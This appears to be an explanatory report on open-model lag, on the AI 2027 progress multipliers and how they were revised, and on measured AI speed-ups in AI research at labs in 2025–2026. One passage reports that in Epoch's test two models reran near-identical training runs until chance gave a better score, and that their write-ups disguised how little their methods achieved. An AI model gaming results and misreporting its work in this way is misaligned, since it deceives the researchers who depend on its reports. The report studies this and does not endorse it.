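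*How far behind are open models?* looked for the effect by comparing public and private tests. Across 17 benchmarks, it found open models four to six months behind on the nine public ones and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, shows the same pattern. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8, and did no better than V4 Pro, which is two months older.

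Factors other than targeted training could also explain the four-month gap between public and private results. The private tests may be harder or cover different skills, and a public test separates strong and weak models less clearly when scores are near the maximum. GLM-5.2 was also 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on the public SWE-bench Verified test. American companies prepare for public tests too, so only the difference in preparation distorts the lag. Private tests may slightly favour American companies, because CAISI sent its private questions to their closed models through cloud services but ran the Chinese models on servers it controlled. The four months are therefore best read as an upper estimate of what targeted training adds.

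Another problem is *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic says it has traced large-scale attempts to distill its models to Chinese laboratories, and the White House made similar accusations after K3 came out. Distillation produces real ability, so a test that measures that ability is not wrong. But the follower can learn only from the answers that the leader's public model will give. American companies block many requests about hacking and biological weapons, so scaling01 reasons that a heavily distilled model should be weaker in those subjects than in ordinary coding.

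K3 seems to fit the idea that heavy distillation leaves a model further behind in hacking than it is overall. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The most capable American models, with their outer safeguards switched off, ran their own code on the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while K3 did so in none. However, K3's weakness could equally come from Moonshot having put little effort into hacking, and GLM-5.2 does not fit the idea. CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of a model from February 2026 and its overall ability similar to that of one from December 2025, which put it about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall.

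According to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought K3's results "impossible to explain through distillation alone". thezvi agrees that distillation clearly contributed but explains far from all of K3's gains, and gives the model's size as a simpler reason. K3's published scores also come from its maximum effort setting, on which it typically uses far more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in similar tests.

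People who tried K3 on their own work could judge it without relying on benchmarks. Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, a competitor, found that in coding sessions K3 matched the best public models of the first quarter of 2026, a lag of three and a half to six and a half months. thezvi guessed six months, and at least four. These are impressions from the first days, when few people had access, but they agree much better with the ECI than with the six-week lag on the Intelligence Index.

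## The progress multipliers in AI 2027

Benchmarks can only show leads that already exist. To forecast how a lead will change as AI speeds up AI research, an analyst needs a progress multiplier for each stage of AI ability. The best-known multipliers underlie *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published that April. It describes OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI takes over its research during 2027 and by December is far better than any person at every intellectual task. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year for this, although their median forecasts were somewhat later.

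Kokotajlo and Lifland worked out the multipliers in the scenario's takeoff supplement. Once OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, they expect its algorithms to improve five times as fast as they would without AI. The multiplier then rises to 25, 250 and 2,000 as the AI reaches three further milestones.

### The four milestones

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
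| Superhuman coder | The coding part of AI research, as well as the best human coder, faster and in many copies | 5 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human AI researcher, faster and in many copies | 25 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every intellectual task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 | December 2027 |

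Under the full definition, a company has a superhuman coder only if 5% of its computing power could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A superhuman researcher meets the same standard for all of an AI researcher's work, including *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected OpenBrain to have the equivalent of ten million Nvidia H100 chips in 2027. With 5% of those it could run 200,000 copies of its AI, which they counted as 50,000 researchers, each working 30 times as fast as the best human.

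AI 2027 defines a superintelligent researcher as one whose lead over a company's best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one, measured on a log scale. If the best researcher is three times as productive as the median, a superintelligent researcher is nine times as productive as the best. AI 2027 defines superintelligence the same way, but across every field.

### From faster coding to a multiplier of 5

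Kokotajlo and Lifland divided AI research into choosing experiments and implementing them. A superhuman coder does only the implementing, and they guessed it would make writing code about 100 times faster. Most of that gain would be lost if nothing else changed, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and think about the results. The multiplier therefore depends on how much more a company could get out of its chips with cheap, fast coding. They listed four ways such coding could help, and one drawback.

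| Effect of a superhuman coder | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrating chips on the most urgent project | 1.5 | 3 |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 | 2 |
| Wasting less computing power | 1.2 | 2 |
| Designing more elaborate experiments | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Shared blind spots, because the copies are alike | 0.8 | 1 |

The largest speedup would come from concentrating chips on fewer projects. A company now spreads its chips over several projects because a team that had all of them would leave many idle while it wrote code. Giving one team all the chips instead of a fifth might make it only 1.5 times as fast. If code took almost no time to write, the team could start each experiment as soon as the last one ended and go about five times as fast. Agents would also reduce waste by checking every experiment for bugs, watching it run and stopping it once the result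 is clear. At present, even medium-sized experiments often run overnight with nobody watching.

The geometric midpoint of each range is the square root of the low estimate times the high one. Multiplying the five midpoints gives 2.12 × 1.55 × 1.55 × 1.28 × 0.89, or 5.8. Kokotajlo and Lifland got the same figure by simulation, with a 90% range from 3.4 to 10. The product would be 1.9 with every factor at its low end and 18 with every factor at its high end. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5 and called it "just a guess". They based none of the ranges on measurements.

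### Three estimates for a superhuman researcher

For the superhuman researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland first added the effects of better research taste to the list of factors. This gave a multiplier of 417, which they set aside because it felt too high.

Independent evidence suggests that multiplying estimates of separate effects overstates the total speedup. In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that each of their colleagues had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast. Their direct estimates of how much faster AI would progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, with a geometric average of about 5. They also estimated the separate effects, such as better debugging and smaller experiments, and those estimates multiplied to an average of 14. Kokotajlo and Lifland used only the multiplication method to estimate the speedup from the superhuman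 coder. If their result of 5.8 were inflated in the same proportion, the corrected figure would be about 2. They treated the problem as one reason to lower their estimate from 5.8 to 5, a mild correction.

Their second estimate for the researcher went through a chain of hypothetical changes to OpenBrain:

- **Everyone works 30 times as fast.** The staff then have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of their own time. In an informal Slack poll, six AI safety researchers said, at the median, that they would work at 60% of their present speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that work at the leading companies depends more on compute and lowered this to 40%. Extrapolating to a thirtieth, they got 22%, and 30 × 0.22 is about 7.
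- **There are 30 times as many workers.** They estimated a further factor of 3.
- **Everyone is as good as the best researcher.** They asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster a company would go if all its staff were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. A real company already has some excellent people, so they counted half the effect on a multiplicative scale, a factor of 2.5.
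- **The workers are less diverse.** This multiplies the total by something between 0.25 and 0.95.

The product is 26, with a 90% range from 8 to 139. The first step contains an error, as the formula gives 26%, not 22%, but this hardly matters next to the uncertainty in the poll. One of the six respondents expected to work at 20% of normal speed with a tenth of the compute. Using that answer in the formula lowers the final multiplier to about 10, while using the poll's median of 60% raises it to about 50.

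The last estimate started from the five company employees' direct answers, which averaged 5. Those answers were about AI progress as a whole, roughly half of which comes from more computing power, so Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the figure to get the effect on algorithms. They then multiplied by 2.5 because their AI workers would all match the best researcher. This gave 24, with a 90% range from 5 to 112.

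AI 2027 uses a multiplier of 25 and notes that the two estimates were surprisingly close. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations use the factor of 2.5 from the same eight people. The two ranges are also so wide that most pairs of guesses would have overlapped.

The last two multipliers also rely on those eight people's estimates. They thought that differences in research taste alone would let a company made up entirely of its best staff progress 3.25 times as fast as one made up of its median staff. A superintelligent researcher is two such steps above the best human, and 3.25² is about 10, so the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. The same reasoning would give a further factor of about 18 for superintelligence, but Kokotajlo and Lifland cut it to 8 because they expected returns to fall, which brings the multiplier to 2,000.

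### How a century of research becomes a year

To turn a multiplier into dates, a forecaster needs to know how much work remains. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore estimated how long OpenBrain's human researchers would need for each step without AI help and with a fixed stock of chips.

AI 2027 gives a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already have the skills of a superhuman researcher, so that the step between them takes no time. Otherwise the company might have to build new training tasks, which AI 2027 estimates would take people about two years, or about five if the training used much more compute. The company might also face an unsolved scientific problem, for which the guess is again about five years. AI 2027 summarises these cases as four years.

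For the step from an AI that matches the best human researcher to a superintelligent one, AI 2027 assumes that progress depends on how many times the total stock of research has doubled. It puts that stock at 10 years' worth when AI matches the median researcher and 15 when it matches the best, an increase by a factor of 1.5. The step to a superintelligent researcher covers twice that distance, so the stock must grow by 1.5², or 2.25, from 15 to about 34 years. That requires 19 more years of work. The result is very sensitive to the guess that going from the median researcher to the best takes five years of work. If it took ten, the same calculation would give 60 years instead of 19. Similar reasoning gave a median of 95 years for the last step, with an 80% range from 2.4 years to a million.

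Dividing work by speed turns these figures into calendar time. If a step needs three years of human work and the multiplier is 5, it takes three-fifths of a year. But the multiplier rises during each step as the AI improves. If T is the human-only time and the multiplier climbs exponentially from m₁ to m₂, then

calendar time = T × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

For the 19-year step, this is 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / 2.3, or 0.3 years. If the multiplier had stayed at 25, the step would have taken nine months.

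| Step | Human-only time | Multiplier rises | Median calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years (15% chance of none) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The simulated median for the whole path was 13 months, longer than the sum of the three medians because a step can exceed its median by much more than it can fall below it. The 80% range for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The simulation treated the multipliers as known, so this range leaves out uncertainty about them. It also leaves out new chips, which would speed up progress. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch expected a slower path, with medians of about seven months for the first step and a year for the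 second.

A multiplier of 250 means that algorithms improve 250 times as fast as they would if the same company were working without AI at that point. By then, progress without AI would be slow because the easy improvements would be gone, so this is not the same as 250 times today's pace. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland said that an AI with a multiplier of a million would still make very little progress if algorithms were already close to the best possible.

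### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, limits how much a job gains when only part of it speeds up. If a share p of the work goes s times as fast and the rest does not change, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it 100 times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or just under 2. If AI made 90% of the work 100 times as fast, the overall speed-up would be about 9. A speed-up of 2,000 is possible only if the part AI doesn't accelerate is less than 0.05% of the work, or 72 seconds of a 40-hour week.

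Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, argued in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that the forecast needs almost every part of AI research to speed up. Researchers collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs and run safety checks, and some of these tasks will be harder to automate than others.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a version of this objection. They imagined an AI that chooses experiments superbly but cannot implement them, in a company where implementation takes half of everyone's time. If each experiment is worth ten times as much as before, progress is ten times as fast even though nobody works any faster. Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 2 if the list of tasks were fixed, but better researchers would change the list. In the forecast for the superhuman coder, smaller and less wasteful experiments change it in a similar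 way.

Newman replied that progress involves too many other activities to be simply the quality of experiments multiplied by the speed of running them. He also expected skill at choosing experiments to arrive well after skill at implementing them. That delay does not affect the multiplier of 5, because Kokotajlo and Lifland left out any help that a superhuman coder might give with choosing experiments.

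Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that each of the later milestones is defined by the AI's weakest relevant skill. A superhuman researcher matches the best people at whatever would otherwise hold the work up, and does it 30 times as fast, so no slow human task is left over. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman accepted this and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. He added that he might now expect the milestones to take longer to reach, because they require much broader ability than he had assumed. The multipliers still stand, but an early date is harder to defend, since a company has to build the first such AI without its help.

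In Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, Newman argued that even a fivefold speed-up would take far more than automating 80% of an engineer's work, because progress also depends on chips and data. He doubted, too, that a company could learn everything it needed inside its own laboratory. For example, nobody at Waymo, Google's driverless-car company, seems to have foreseen that its idle cars would honk at one another through the night when it rented a car park beside two blocks of flats in San Francisco. If superintelligence requires many lessons of this kind, some of the 95 years of work in the last step cannot shrink to weeks.

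### Whether researchers can stand in for computing power

Once all the labour is automated, the chips that run the experiments are the remaining limit. The forecast then depends on how well more or better researchers can make up for a fixed supply of chips.

The poll about working with a tenth of the compute can't settle this. Let L be the amount of research labour and C the amount of compute, both equal to 1 for a company today. The way Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolated the poll amounts to the formula

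speed of progress = L^0.6 × C^0.4

Under this formula, more labour always helps, without limit. An alternative with a ceiling is

speed of progress = (0.73 × L^(−0.5) + 0.27 × C^(−0.5))^(−2)

The constants in the second formula are illustrative, chosen so that it also gives 40% of normal speed with a tenth of the compute.

| Change to the company | Speed without a ceiling | Speed with a ceiling |
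|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the compute | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 30 times the labour | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| 900 times the labour | 59 | 12 |
| Unlimited labour | Unlimited | 14 |

The two formulas give the same answer to the poll question and nearly the same answer for staff who work 30 times as fast. Their answers differ by a factor of five for 30 times as many staff, each working 30 times as fast, which is roughly what the milestones describe. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure for that case, before they adjusted for talent, was 7 × 3, or 21, which lies between the two answers. Nobody has observed a company with such a workforce.

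A commenter on Newman's work reversed the question by imagining a company with OpenAI's chips but only 300 mediocre researchers who think 100 times more slowly. The commenter argued that this company would surely make far less progress than OpenAI, so a company with many excellent, fast researchers should make far more. Newman found this helpful but was not fully persuaded, and the formula with a ceiling shows why the inference can fail. Under that formula, making researchers 100 times slower cuts progress by a factor of 57, while making them 100 times faster raises it by a factor of only 8.5.

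Kokotajlo and Lifland's better argument is about the quality of research. A shortage of chips may limit what more labour can achieve, but an AI with more research taste gets more from every chip. They cited the answers of their eight friends, the very high pay of top researchers and the steady improvement of models at a fixed compute cost. All three suggest that, within the human range, better researchers get more from a company's chips. Multipliers of 250 and beyond require this trend to continue far above the best humans, and there are no data on whether it does. Newman gave an example of what a 2,500-fold speed-up might require: choosing experiments ten times as well, learning five times as much from each, avoiding the bugs that now waste half of all experiments, and using a twenty-fifth of the compute.

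Forecasters often express the disagreement with a single number, r, which is how many times AI's research output doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If AI does all the research, the next doubling of the total takes twice as much work, but the AI works 2^r times as fast, so it takes 2^(1−r) times as long. Progress therefore accelerates when r is above 1, even without new chips, and slows down when r is below 1.

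Kokotajlo and Lifland's assumptions imply an r of about 4, so that each doubling would take an eighth as long as the one before. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, estimated an r of 2 in 2022 and later lowered it to 1.2, at which each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who worked on automation at Epoch AI, argued that r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for the need for experiments and data. If r did start above 1, they expected it to fall below 1 before algorithms became ten times as efficient.

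Part of the disagreement with Davidson is about what to measure. Davidson mainly looked at how much less compute new algorithms need to match an old model, then doubled the result to allow for abilities that old algorithms could not reach. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought doubling was too little. Their objection has some merit, since the methods of 2015 might not produce a 2025 model with any amount of compute. But their higher figure therefore depends on a quantity they admit is hard to measure. Their r of 4 came from the same guess that matching the best researcher takes five years of work. If it takes ten years, r falls to 2.3.

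### The authors' revisions

In December 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced the forecasts behind *AI 2027* with the AI Futures Model, in which AI speeds up research much less before coding is fully automated. One reason was a mistake in the old forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive. Lifland explained on AXRP that the team had assumed a multiplier of 2 would double the rate of algorithmic progress for as long as it lasted. But faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the effect on that rate fades. The forecast for the steps after the superhuman coder did not have this mistake, because there the human-only time and the multiplier refer to the same stage of research.

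The new model also counts the compute that experiments need. With Lifland's median settings, its forecast for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The smaller effect of early AI accounted for about two of those five years, and the limit on experiments for about one more. Newspapers reported the change as a retreat from *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* is a rebuttal to those reports. Lifland's personal forecast had moved much less than the model's, since his median for a superhuman coder was already 2030 when *AI 2027* came out.

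In the AI Futures Model, faster coding alone can't produce very large multipliers. Lifland recalled that even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15 times, because chips and the choice of experiments would then limit progress. Any explosive growth has to come mainly from research taste. Making algorithms ten times as efficient requires accumulated research to grow by some factor, and the better algorithms improve AI's taste, which raises research output. Growth accelerates if output rises by a larger factor than accumulated research had to. With Lifland's median settings it doesn't, and each doubling of the multiplier through taste alone takes 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of the simulations the doublings get faster.

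More detailed models have not made the forecast dates much more certain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It objects that a single parameter in the larger model, which governs whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, could move the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

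The forecasts moved earlier again in April 2026, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an *automated coder* forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is a less demanding milestone than a superhuman coder. It is reached when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The main reason for the change in forecasts was faster progress on METR's measure of task length.

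By August the group preferred to extrapolate the speed-up that AI gives to coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), subtract 1 from the speed-up, so that zero means no effect, and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The remainder must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. The present speed-up is disputed. If it is 1.2, the date would be May 2029, and if it is 4, September 2027. These speed-ups are for coding alone, and the multiplier for research as a whole is lower.

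The August version also accounts for the time needed to train a new model before improved algorithms can be used, which makes very rapid takeoffs less likely. In the other direction, Lifland raised the estimated gap in research taste between median and top researchers from 3.7 to 4 times, and assumed that AI's taste would improve faster, because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. In preliminary results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. This is more direct evidence than a poll of eight friends, but the test leaves out judgements that can't be checked quickly, which are a large part of research.

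Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. The multiplier was well behind the other measures, partly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had come to think that AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than they had assumed when they wrote the scenario.

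The group published another update in the autumn, after a METR report on work inside Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and presented this as a disagreement with the group's more confident forecast. In the original scenario, OpenBrain reaches that milestone in August 2027.

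## Measured speed-ups at AI companies in 2025 and 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland based their multipliers on little more than guesses and small polls. Evaluators and the companies themselves have since measured how much AI speeds up real work, with results ranging from a 19% slowdown to a twelvefold gain. Much of that spread arises because the measurements compare different things.

### Four kinds of speed-up

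A *task speed-up* compares how long one piece of work takes with and without AI. *Researcher uplift* compares how much a person gets done overall, including the parts of the job that AI doesn't help with. The *progress multiplier* compares how fast a company's algorithms improve. The *total speed-up* compares how fast its models gain ability, which depends on growth in chips as well as better algorithms.

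The same AI can produce a different number for each of these measures. Suppose a coding agent (a program in which a model writes, runs and corrects code by itself) halves coding time, a task speed-up of 2. A researcher who codes for half the week now finishes the week's work in three-quarters of a week, so the uplift is 1.33. If all the researchers get this uplift but the company has no more chips for their experiments, the formula L^0.6 × C^0.4 from the last section gives a progress multiplier of about 1.2. If algorithms supply half of the growth in effective compute, the total speed-up is about 1.1.

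The numbers do not have to shrink at each stage. An agent may suggest a good idea or run an experiment that would not have been worth a researcher's trouble before, and either could raise the progress multiplier without making any existing task faster. But a task speed-up alone is not enough to work out the progress multiplier.

### Developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran the best-known trial of task speed, with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR chose at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers thought AI had made them faster.

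That result is now out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR thinks these figures probably understate the gain, because the developers and tasks that benefited most from AI were dropping out of the trial. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The slowdown of early 2025 had probably ended, but the trial gives little idea of how large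 the gain had become.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses a newer design in which every participant does the same job. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which adapts an existing model by training it further. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released four months after Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a task speed-up of 1.8. This compares two AIs, so the gain over working with no AI could be larger. However, the pilot was small, and the job had a clear score, which suits AI better than most research does.

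### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, reports how often coding agents succeed at the tasks OpenAI's researchers give them. Agents working alone completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

A success rate can be converted into a rough speed-up. If researchers gave agents every two-to-four-hour task, lost no time on failures and never had to check a success, they would still have to do 54% of the work themselves, so they would finish it 1.9 times as fast. At the March success rate, they would finish it 1.3 times as fast. Time spent checking would lower these figures, and time saved by agents' partly finished work would raise them.

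Success varies greatly with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from the same study, both reported in the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Work handed to agents | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
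| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. The results also depend on what counts as success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), a similar study from September, used an AI system to judge the outcomes, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks judged successful had needed at least one human intervention. METR's *Notes* include a finding that software project maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

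Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses the same kind of data to challenge *AI 2027* and METR's trend. The length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than either implied. This is a good reason not to treat benchmark tasks as ordinary work. It is weaker evidence that progress is slow, because researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder or vaguer tasks.

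OpenAI's other figures are about how much its researchers use AI. By October, each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays a day, 11 times as much as before, and the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. thezvi's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* quotes an OpenAI statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Heavy use shows that researchers find agents worth having, but it also takes up chips that could otherwise run experiments.

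### How much more researchers get done

The highest estimates come from asking people about their own work. Technical staff surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own employees gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew how badly the developers in the 2025 trial had judged their own speed.

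Anthropic's staff gave far higher answers. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's best internal model in October 2026 reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined the polls and considered them very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, its lack of detail and the framing of its questions.

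Records of finished code avoid the problem of self-reporting, but more code may not mean more useful work. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code a day to its products and tools in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone, under standard economic assumptions and if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

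Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. Suppose a researcher's output is (code)^(1/3) × (everything else)^(2/3), with the exponents chosen only for illustration. If everything else stays the same, eight times as much code doubles output, because the cube root of eight is two. If agents write twice as many lines as a person would for the same purpose, the useful increase in code is only fourfold, and output rises by a factor of about 1.6.

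OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, a question that is harder to answer carelessly. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. These answers imply a speed-up if we assume that a team's speed is L^a × C^(1−a), where L is its labour and C its compute. A team that would accept 40% fewer people must be getting a speed-up of at least 1/0.6^a from its agents, and one that would accept 30% less compute must be getting at least 1/0.7^(1−a). The two factors are equal, at about 1.2, when a is about 0.41.

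So the median answers imply that agents make a team about 1.2 times as fast. With the earlier exponents of 0.6 and 0.4, the headcount answer gives 1.4 and the compute answer gives 1.15. The question was hypothetical, and a team can't rearrange its work much in three months. But it was about the output of a whole team with limited chips, which is closer to a progress multiplier than a person's feeling of being 12 times as productive.

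### Whether agents can improve algorithms alone

No company can measure its progress multiplier by comparing itself with an otherwise identical company that doesn't use AI, so evaluators have instead tested whether agents can find better training methods without human help.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's first such test. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to each find a new method that would beat a strong existing one, with 3,000 GPU-hours apiece and no internet access. It then compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method that trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

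Sol reached 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training considerably, and correcting for training time lowered the figure to 15%. Sol also seems to have adapted techniques it had already learned. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups disguised how little their methods had achieved. A researcher using such results would have to recheck all of them, which would take back some of the time saved.

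Newer models failed to match the SDPO paper even though their training data probably included it. GPT-6 Astra did best, partly reconstructing the method, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Part of the difficulty was therefore in getting an idea to work after coming up with it.

Other tests of research without human help support the same conclusion. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both sets of results.

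METR has compared agents with people by cost, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR estimated that a person needs about 16 hours of work for each further 1% of speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Agents were better value than a person only on budgets of $3,300 at most.

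None of this sets an upper limit on the progress multiplier, because companies mostly use AI to help researchers rather than replace them. OpenAI's staff credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pretraining researchers had worked out ideas with the company's agent, Codex, and one said it had supplied important ones. An assistant that saves a good researcher time can speed up progress well before it can invent a method like SDPO.

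### Whether models are improving faster

If AI is speeding up research, models should also be gaining ability faster than before. METR had unusual access to evidence on this while working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It saw scores of unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and staff numbers, and conducted about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's findings at length ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI).

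Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's own version of the ECI 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that the models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, but that the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic had published lower figures in its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. The cards give a speed-up of 1.5 or more for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

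OpenAI's figures show much less acceleration than Anthropic's. On OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 1.2 times the 14 points a year that Epoch found for the leading models since late 2024. This is partly because Epoch's rate already includes the faster progress that began with reasoning models, while Anthropic's baseline starts before them.

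The most striking figure is for *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure how well it predicts by the *loss*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, gives a loss on OpenAI's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

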